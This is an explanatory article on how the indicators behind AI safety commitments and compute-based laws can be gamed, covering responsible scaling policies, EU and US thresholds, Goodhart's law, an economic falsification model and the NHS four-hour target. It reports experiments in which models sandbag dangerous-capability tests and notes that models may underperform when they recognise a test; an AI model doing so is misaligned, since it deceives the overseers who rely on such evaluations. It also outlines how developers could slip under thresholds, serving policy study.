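# Manipulating the indicators that trigger AI safety and policy commitments

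## What a trigger is and where AI policy uses one

A trigger is a rule that calls for a stated action when an indicator crosses a threshold. AI companies and governments use triggers to decide in advance what they will do as AI systems become more capable. A company may promise stronger security once its model reaches a certain level on tests of dangerous knowledge. A law may require a developer to report to a regulator once it has used a certain amount of computing power to train a model. The indicators in these examples are the test result and the amount of computing power.

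Anyone who gains or loses from the response has a reason to care about the indicator's reading. A company that would have to delay a product would want a low reading, while its rivals might prefer a high one. Manipulation means deliberately moving an indicator without a matching change in what it stands for. The problem is much older than AI, and much of the evidence about it comes from finance and public administration.

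### From a danger to a response in five steps

To build a trigger, someone has to name a quantity of concern, choose an indicator to stand in for it, measure the indicator, set a threshold and attach a response. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a commitment on chemical and biological weapons that shows how much can go wrong in these steps.

The concern is how much an AI model raises the chance that a person without specialist training could make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can observe this directly. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the experiment that would measure it: give determined novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that has no model. No one will run this experiment because it is too dangerous.

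So developers choose an indicator. Karnofsky describes several, from the most informative to the most practical. Novices could attempt laboratory tasks about as hard as the real ones but with a harmless substitute. Human experts could play a future AI and advise novices by text message, which would show where advice helps most and supply material for automated tests. Or testers could just ask the model chemistry and biology questions, which is how most testing was done in 2024.

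A model's abilities are hard to measure because its score depends on the testers as well as the model. Testers can use better prompts, extra training or more tools to bring out abilities that a first attempt missed, a process called elicitation. A score can also overstate a model's abilities if the training data contained the answers.

The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It includes no numbers. Karnofsky's illustrative version is more specific. The novice has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a "substantial" chance of success means, for instance, more than 10 percent. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

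Anthropic calls this response ASL-3 protections. It includes classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Anthropic activated this package in May 2025. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written after he had joined the company, explains that Anthropic did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, says this is partly because its models now pass most of the quick tests, while the laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are out before the results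 are in. The rest of the reason is that the chosen indicator, answering questions about biology, is much easier than building a weapon. A model that fails the tests is therefore probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

### Why people want triggers

In AI policy, such rules are usually called if-then commitments. Karnofsky's 2024 paper is the standard statement of the idea, which he had worked on in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He credits the term to an earlier paper. His formula is: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays.

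The main attraction of triggers is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities very soon are unlikely to agree on restrictions today with people who expect them late or never, but both groups can agree on what should happen if the capability arrives. The first group expects the rule to bring in safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. Triggers also help companies plan. A company that expects a capability in a few years can work out what security it needs by then, and Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to step up hiring for this reason.

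But the bargain holds only while both camps trust the measurement. If they don't, their disagreement about how near the danger is becomes a disagreement about the tests. Something like this happened to Anthropic, which had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It concedes that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that its own uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders.

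Karnofsky also did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thought the approach was a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents. Because careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, he suggested that early commitments could include escape clauses.

Even so, companies adopted these policies quickly. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories,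 including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published no framework.

The frameworks vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the twelve frameworks a median score of about 18 percent and finds many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic retreated from that commitment in February 2026, replacing it with plans and public reports.

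### Triggers in force in late 2026

Legislators have adopted triggers in two forms. Some rules have companies write their own. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for measurable risk tiers. Other rules set the threshold in the law itself, usually as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. US export controls similarly set thresholds for chips, using a measure of processing power called total processing performance.

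The table gives the main examples. For the companies, it shows only selected thresholds. The OpenAI entry comes from the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and METR's extracts from it.

| Rule | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4: weapons | Tests and expert judgement | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Keep up ASL-3 protections or better |
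| Anthropic, same policy: automated AI research | Pace of AI progress, observed or expected | Double the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Outside review of risk reports, plus security and monitoring projects |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tests and expert judgement | "High" capability | Safeguards before release and security controls |
| OpenAI, same framework | Tests and expert judgement | "Critical" capability | Safeguards during development as well |
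| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Tests and expert judgement | "Critical Capability Levels" | Security and deployment measures |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Training compute, plus company revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework |
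| US chip export controls | Total processing performance | 4,800 or more, with lower limits for some dense chips | Licence for export to China and some other countries |

The legal thresholds are precise but only loosely related to the harm, since the amount of compute is a poor guide to a model's usefulness for weapons. Company thresholds track the harm more closely but are vaguer. The response that a threshold triggers can also be vague. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified what reaching "Critical" would require in practice.

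No AI rule in force appears to depend on a market price, or on a forecast by anyone outside the company that the rule binds. Some company commitments do depend on the company's own forecasts. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tighter security if its models reached "high" risk or if it forecast that they would. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers progress that the company observes or expects, and in November 2026 the company's own forecast triggered it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share-offering document of November 10 in which Anthropic based its conclusion that the threshold was met on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because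 expected progress alone can meet the threshold.

Some other triggers exist only as proposals:

- Limits on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested in November that developers agree on such limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He is OpenAI's chief scientist. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.
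- Legal "speed limits" on AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include them, so that AI systems do not take over the whole work of improving AI. He heads Anthropic.
- Forecasts. A rule could fire when a panel of experts or a forecasting crowd puts the probability of some event above a set level.
- Market prices. A rule could read a prediction market, where contracts pay out if a stated event happens, or the price of shares or bonds. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2000 for choosing policies by such markets.

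An indicator becomes a trigger when someone attaches a threshold and a response to it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic presents them as information for the public. If a law later made one of these figures a trigger, the company would have a new reason to care about its value.

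### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was one of two social scientists who described this effect in the 1970s. British officials had found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, but it broke down when they tried to use it to set policy. Goodhart concluded in a 1975 conference paper that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.

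In a related argument about evaluating social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. One of his examples was school test scores, which can be a fair guide to learning under ordinary teaching. When teachers teach to the test, the scores lose that value and the teaching gets worse.

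The two laws overlap, but Goodhart's law doesn't require dishonesty, because a relationship can fail simply when people adapt to a new policy. Campbell's law adds corruption and damage to the work itself. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's policy includes a mild example of such damage. The security standard led staff to focus on a few prominent measures for protecting model weights, and he worries that this may have caused the company to neglect duller, more general security.

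### Manipulation, avoidance, error and changing the rule

A reading can fail to bring the right response without anyone having manipulated it, so it helps to keep four things apart.

The clearest AI example of manipulation is an experiment in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to do worse on questions about dangerous capabilities without lowering their general scores (*AI Sandbagging*, 2024). A developer could do the same to stay below a threshold without making the model any less dangerous. With AI, the model under test may also distort the result. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

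Avoidance is lawful, and the indicator's reading is accurate. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections that fell just outside the rule. The connections really were slower, but not by enough to matter much for training AI, and a year later the government revised the rule to cover the A800.

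An indicator can mislead even when nobody has manipulated it. Language models handle text in pieces called tokens. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average error per token. A regulator who compared the two companies' figures directly would therefore place Anthropic too close to a common limit.

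Finally, whoever wrote a trigger can change the rule and leave the indicator alone. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it moved AI-driven persuasion risks out of the framework, to handle them through usage restrictions and investigations of misuse. The change may well have been sensible, but it meant that a persuasion test result that could have triggered a response under the old framework would not trigger one under the new version.

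Weak elicitation gives a low score whether the testers were short of time or were told not to look too hard, so outsiders often can't tell which happened.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm occurs when a trigger fails to fire despite a real danger, and a false alarm occurs when it fires without one. For a given test, a lower threshold means fewer missed alarms and more false ones. Karnofsky's 2024 paper recommends erring toward a lower threshold, with a buffer, so that the response is required when a capability seems near, not only once it is clearly present.

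The burden of proof has the same effect as a buffer. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about weapons in May 2025. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a danger will miss fewer real dangers, but it will also act on some that don't exist. This has drawbacks beyond the cost of the safeguards. Karnofsky thinks that if one company slowed down on ambiguous evidence, most people would see it as crying wolf.

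It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether the danger behind an alarm was real. If the safeguards work, no attack happens, but no attack would have happened if there had never been any danger either. It was still unclear which was true of Anthropic's May 2025 alarm when Karnofsky wrote about it in February 2026.

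## Who gains from moving an indicator, and at what cost

Missed alarms and false alarms both benefit someone. Nobody has publicly shown that a company or government manipulated an indicator to control an AI trigger, so most of the evidence about who might do so and why comes from experiments and other industries.

### Actors and motives

Developers have the most direct control over the indicators, because they usually run the tests, count the computing power and write up the results. They want high scores to show customers and investors, who pay for capable models, but low scores where a high one would trigger costly safeguards. Often both scores reflect the same ability. For example, a model that is better at biology is more useful both to a drug company and to someone planning an attack.

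If everyone relied on one published score, these motives would partly cancel out, because a developer that lowered its biology score would make its model less attractive to drug companies. But developers can use separate tests for separate audiences, and the sandbagging experiment by van der Weij and colleagues suggests that they could lower only the dangerous-capability scores. Meta has already inflated a score for the public. In April 2025 it entered a public ranking with a version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to human voters, but released a different version.

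The staff of one company can have conflicting motives too. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl) studied loan officers who had an incentive to make more loans but had to follow a cut-off based only on recorded data. The officers increasingly retried applications until they crossed the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. An AI team with a launch date to meet could similarly rerun a safety test under different settings and report the most convenient result.

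In the table, "up" means toward firing the trigger, except in the row on customers and investors, where it means a better score. "Plausible" means the motive makes sense but there is no documented AI case.

| Actor | Direction | Means | Restraints | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, facing regulators | Down | Weak elicitation, selective reporting | Audits, whistleblowers, penalties | Plausible; experiments show it can work |
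| Developer, facing customers and investors | Up | Tuning a model for the test, reporting the best run | Independent tests, customers' own experience | Documented |
| Rival developers | Up for a competitor's model | Publicising its failures, lobbying over test methods | The same rule may bind them | Plausible |
| Investors and traders | Either, depending on what they hold | Trades or rumours that move a price | Trading losses, market-abuse law | Plausible |
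| Governments | Down for favoured firms, up for others | Choosing the tests, pressing the evaluators | Courts, legislatures, published methods | Plausible |
| Campaigners | Up if they want restrictions, down if they oppose them | Publicising extreme results | Loss of credibility, little access | Plausible |
| Outside evaluators | Down to keep access or fees, up to attract attention | Choosing how hard to test and how to word findings | Reputation, repeat tests by others | Plausible |
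| AI systems under test | Usually down | Underperforming when they recognise a test | Monitoring, comparison with other evidence | Documented in experiments |

Evaluators usually need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and they may not be invited back after a harsh report. Even an evaluator who ignores this pressure can produce a low reading if their access is limited. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that outside testers, including government institutes, often get less access than a developer's own staff. He proposes giving less credit for testing with limited access. Under his illustrative weights, an hour spent only sending a model questions would count a fifth as much as an hour with full access to its internals.

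Governments could distort a reading in either direction. Mehta worries that industry could capture a regulator, and that a regulator could use safety reporting to watch or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. He calls the second danger live, citing recent reversals in US policy and the conversion of the federal AI safety institute into a body more focused on standards and innovation. Those changes are good evidence that official priorities can shift quickly, but not that any official has tampered with a reading.

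Rivals, campaigners and traders rarely have access to a developer's internal tests, so they would have more influence over indicators that outsiders help to produce, such as public forecasts and market prices.

### A simple model of falsification

A simple economic model helps to show when a developer gains from distorting an indicator. Suppose a regulator scores AI models for dangerous capabilities from 0 to 100, and a developer must carry out a response that costs it *B* if its model's reported score reaches a threshold *T*. The model's true score is *x*, but the developer can lower the reported score by *m* points at a cost of *cm*². This cost rises steeply because a small shift can be mistaken for chance variation, while a large one needs more people to cooperate and is easier to detect.

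A developer whose model truly scores above *T* has to remove *x* − *T* points. This is worthwhile if

*c*(*x* − *T*)² < *B*, or equivalently *x* < *T* + √(*B*/*c*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response costs $200 million, the threshold is 50, and lowering a reported score costs *c* times the square of the points hidden, where *c* is $2 million. The square root of 200/2 is 10, so developers will report every true score between 50 and 60 as just under 50. Hiding a true score of 53 costs $18 million, and hiding 58 costs $128 million. At 60 the cost reaches $200 million and the developer gains nothing. In practice, the law applies only to models with a true score of 60 or more. A chart of the reported scores would show bunching just below 50 and a gap from 50 to 60.

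A tougher response makes this worse. If the response cost $800 million, developers would hide scores of up to 70. (A response that grew gradually with the score would reduce the temptation, because no single point would be worth so much.)

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. A rival that would gain $50 million if the trigger fired, and faced the same costs of distorting the score, would raise the measured score to the threshold whenever the true score was between 45 and 50.

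The regulator can allow for the cheating by lowering the threshold to 40. Developers will then hide true scores of up to 50, so the trigger fires on exactly the models the regulator originally wanted to catch. But developers with true scores between 40 and 50, whose models the regulator never meant to restrict, now spend money to get below 40. This costs $162 million at a true score of 49, and an average of about $67 million if scores are spread evenly across the range. An honest developer with a score of 45 is even worse off, because it must pay for the full $200 million response.

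The fix also requires the regulator to know what distortion costs, which will vary between companies. Suppose one developer is good at gaming the test and has a *c* of $0.5 million, while another is clumsy or scrupulous and has a *c* of $8 million. With the threshold at 40, the first can hide true scores of up to 60 and the second only up to 45. A model with a true score of 58 could then avoid triggering the response, while a safer one with a score of 46 triggered it.

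### Muddled information

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), an economics paper, studies a more general form of this difference between companies. In its model, people differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can change what others observe. An observer who sees only the result can't tell how much of it comes from each. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from the result about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

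Gaming makes an indicator less informative because some actors are better at it than others. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the observer could subtract the same amount from every reading and lose no information.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) uses a simple model in which each reading is the natural action plus a shift that grows with the stakes and with gaming ability. Suppose the natural actions and the shifts are unrelated and have equal variance. Half of the variance in the readings then reflects real differences. If the stakes double, every shift doubles and the variance of the shifts quadruples, so only a fifth of the variance reflects real differences. Higher stakes would therefore make a ranking of AI developers by test score increasingly reflect their skill at managing test scores.

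The 2019 paper also finds that showing an action to more observers can make it less informative to those who already relied on it, because a larger audience gives people more reason to game it. For example, a safety score could become less informative to a regulator if investors started to trade on it.

There is evidence that raising the stakes does not always make an indicator less informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test, some as a low-stakes check on schools and others to get into top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier families paid for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did in college. The ability to game the test seems to have included something that mattered for success at university. It is harder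 to see why skill at hiding dangerous capabilities would go along with safety, so the Brazilian result probably offers AI regulators little reassurance.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

An indicator can fail under pressure even if no one deliberately distorts it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms of failure, which need different remedies.

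In the **regressional** case, an imperfect measure is the true value plus some noise, so selecting for an extreme reading also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest danger score, that score will, on average, be partly due to luck. This can happen without cheating, and penalties won't prevent it, but a statistician can correct for it. If the true values and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a reading 20 points below average implies a true value about 10 points below.

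The size of the problem depends on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, higher readings among the top readings go with lower true values.

An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. A capability test that is too easy similarly can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

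In the causal case, acting on an indicator can break its link with the goal. The simplest example is someone changing pupils' marks without improving their learning. A teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique may raise their marks on two tests but also make each test a worse predictor of the other.

In the adversarial case, other people have their own goals and respond to the measure. They may already have a reason to interfere, or the regulator's incentive may create one. The usual example of an incentive creating the reason is a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though the story may not be historical. The falsification model is another example, because a developer has no reason to hide a score of 53 until a $200 million response depends on it.

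### England's four-hour target

English hospitals offer a large real-world test of the model. In 2000 the government pledged that by 2004 no one would spend more than four hours in an emergency department before admission, transfer or discharge. The eventual rule required hospitals to meet this limit for 98 percent of patients, and the government lowered this to 95 percent in 2010.

Some hospital managers lost their jobs over poor waiting times. A hospital that missed the 95 percent waiting-time target in a given week of 2011/12 paid about $300 for each late patient, when it earned an average of $140 per patient (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*).

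Under the model, departures should bunch just before four hours and be scarce just after. In *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*, Locker and Mason (2005) found a peak close to the limit. Gruber and colleagues found a very large spike at four hours in records of 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013. Data from a major US hospital without the target had no such spike.

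Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe the English regime as targets combined with "an element of terror", and argue that it rested on the assumption that gaming and measurement problems didn't matter. Their examples include patients who had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of treating them within four hours of entry. Staff could meet the target this way without faking the times, because an accurate record of the time since entry would leave out the wait outside.

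Another paper by Bevan and Hood, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, explains why outsiders learn so little when a hospital reports meeting a target. Everything may be fine. Care that nobody measures may have got worse, or staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose. Or the hospital may have missed the target and hidden this with ambiguous or false data.

Gruber and colleagues had enough data to separate some of these possibilities. Invented times tend to favour some last digits over others, so they checked the last digits of the recorded waiting times and concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1 percent of records. Many hospitals also paid heavy fines after narrowly missing the target, which is odd if staff could easily alter a few records. In 2011/12, 23 percent of hospitals missed it by less than two percentage points. Admissions,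 costs and deaths also changed sharply at four hours, which false timestamps alone could not explain.

Most of the spike seems to have come from real changes in care. The target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people. Some of this was a kind of gaming. The extra admissions involved little further treatment and seem to have been made to meet the target, and they helped raise government payments for inpatient care by roughly 5 percent. But among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent, and deaths within a year fell by 3 percent.

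Faster treatment is the most likely reason for the effect on deaths. Both that effect and the time saved varied with how ill patients were. The effect on deaths varied little with how crowded the wards were, although crowding strongly affected how many extra patients doctors admitted.

The researchers had no comparison group of English hospitals without the target and no systematic data from before it began. They therefore fitted a smooth curve to visits much shorter or longer than four hours and used it to estimate what would have happened near the limit without the incentive. The estimates depend on that curve and on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed longer. Checks on age and other characteristics supported this assumption. The estimates cover only the short-run effect of the incentive and leave out the effects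 of the new staff and computer systems that hospitals had brought in because of the target.

The falsification model therefore predicts the shape of the hospital data but does not show what caused it. Its cost term could equally describe the effort of treating patients faster, and a manager who finds this easier than faking records will produce the same spike. Hospitals could not keep meeting the target indefinitely. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that England had not met even the 95 percent target since July 2015, as attendances rose.

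Bunching of AI models just below a regulatory threshold does not by itself prove fraud. Developers might have falsified their readings, or they might have built less capable models to avoid the rule. To tell which happened, an auditor needs evidence that the developer does not control. In the hospital study, the data on deaths came from the national statistics office, and the hospitals could not edit it.

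## Training compute and chip specifications

A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and would struggle afterwards to hide the chips and electricity it used. A false count is therefore hard to maintain, but developers have many lawful ways to build a capable model with fewer operations.

### Counting operations

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each token of text, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. During training it also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. So

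training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, to process each token, and the formula includes only those. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 4 percent below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and training on another 700 billion tokens would put the model over it.

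Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 28 days at 40 percent of that peak, they perform about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, close to the first estimate. If the developer had estimated utilisation at 42 percent, the same run would have come out just above the EU threshold. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models cover both methods and tolerate an error of up to 30 percent, so even an honest estimate can easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

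An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although many chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. A developer that trains in 16-bit format will therefore report fewer operations for the same hardware and time than one that trains in 8-bit format.

### What the laws require

In the EU, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and explain how it calculated the figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*. This deadline can fall before training ends, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate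 cybersecurity. It can argue that its model is less capable than the Commission presumes, but it bears the burden of proof.

California's SB 53 applies to any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than 10^26 operations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. These companies must publish a report with each new model above the threshold and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Companies above the law's revenue limit must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

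New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how legislators rewrote it in March 2026 to match most of California's law, including the 10^26 threshold. New York will give developers only 72 hours to report most incidents, and large developers will have to register with the regulator and pay a fee. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

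The laws differ more in what developers have to count:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic training data | Included | Not mentioned in the definition | Not mentioned in the definition |
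| Modification by another company | Usually a new model if it takes over a third of the original compute | Added to the original training run | Added to the original training run |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Clause removed in March 2026 |

The EU's one-third test is only a guide. The Commission decides case by case whether a modification has changed a model significantly, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If a company modifies someone else's model and doesn't know how much compute the original took, the guidelines supply fixed figures to use instead, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (Slaughter and May).

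### How a capable model can stay below a threshold

The most common way to stay under a compute threshold is to train more efficiently. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model design and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models. But efficiency gains of any size let developers train more capable models under a fixed threshold each year. Developers would pursue these gains even without regulation because they save money.

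Distillation is also ordinary engineering. A developer uses a large model, or text it has written, to train a smaller one with similar abilities that is cheaper to run. Suppose a large model with 500 billion active parameters took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Generating 2 trillion tokens of training text with it, at two operations per parameter per token, takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a smaller model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the total is 3.8 × 10^24, well below its threshold of 10^25. This total excludes the large model's own training, which made the smaller one so capable.

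New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators removed the clause when they aligned the law with California's.

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to generate one answer of 1,000 tokens, and a thousand times as many to make a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each. These operations don't add to training compute unless the developer uses the answers to train a model.

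Each of these three techniques counts as avoidance if a developer chooses it to stay below a threshold. Outsiders could rarely tell, because the developer would usually also have a commercial reason for using it.

If a developer splits training into 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total is still above the EU threshold. Reporting only the pretraining would be false, because all three laws require developers to include later training. The outcome is less clear when an independent company does the second stage. If it used 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total would be 1.19 × 10^25, but the modification would fall just short of the one-third test. Deliberately arranging this would be avoidance, and the Commission could still decide that the change was significant. In California, the company would have to add its own compute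 to the original developer's.

To calculate training compute, a developer has to estimate its chips' utilisation and decide how to treat a run that it abandoned and restarted. It can make these choices honestly, but choosing a defensible method because it gives the lower figure is closer to avoidance. Leaving out a training stage that the rules include, or reporting a utilisation that the developer knows is too low, is false reporting.

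### Anthropic's training runs

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes him as writing that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. An EU count could be higher if it included compute for synthetic data that Anthropic's figure left out.

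Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026, a Chinese news report on his post). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

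In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million on the chips in the earlier example, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. A law based only on the size of single training runs would miss most of the company's compute spending.

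In the forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 operations. One model above that threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law, but the duties attached to individual models would still not cover its smaller models, however capable they were.

Nesov had guessed that an earlier group of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. After the disclosure, he lowered his estimate of the hardware from about 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000 and guessed that Anthropic had trained in 16-bit format, not 8-bit. These changes cut his compute estimate to roughly a quarter, and if he is right, much of his original error came from the number format.

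Nobody has shown that Anthropic kept its runs small to stay below the threshold, and the company has been asking since June 2026 for the large-developer threshold to be lowered to 10^25, according to 机器之心. A lower threshold would make it harder for Anthropic to benefit from its low counts.

The disclosure is more worrying for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN argues that unmonitored clusters may be able to train dangerous models sooner than the agreements' designers had assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations before recent efficiency gains would still take about 10^26 after them, and that a stronger model would take more.

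### Chips designed to fit the rules

The clearest case in AI policy of products designed around a threshold is the series of chips that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, built for China, starting with the A800. Nobody has published comparable evidence of developers designing a training run around a legal threshold.

Under the US Commerce Department's rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met both of two conditions. The first was a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by the number of bits corrects for number format, which a count of training operations does not do. The second was a connection to other chips with a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

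Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the company did the same with the more powerful H100, cutting its connection from 900 to 400 to make the H800.

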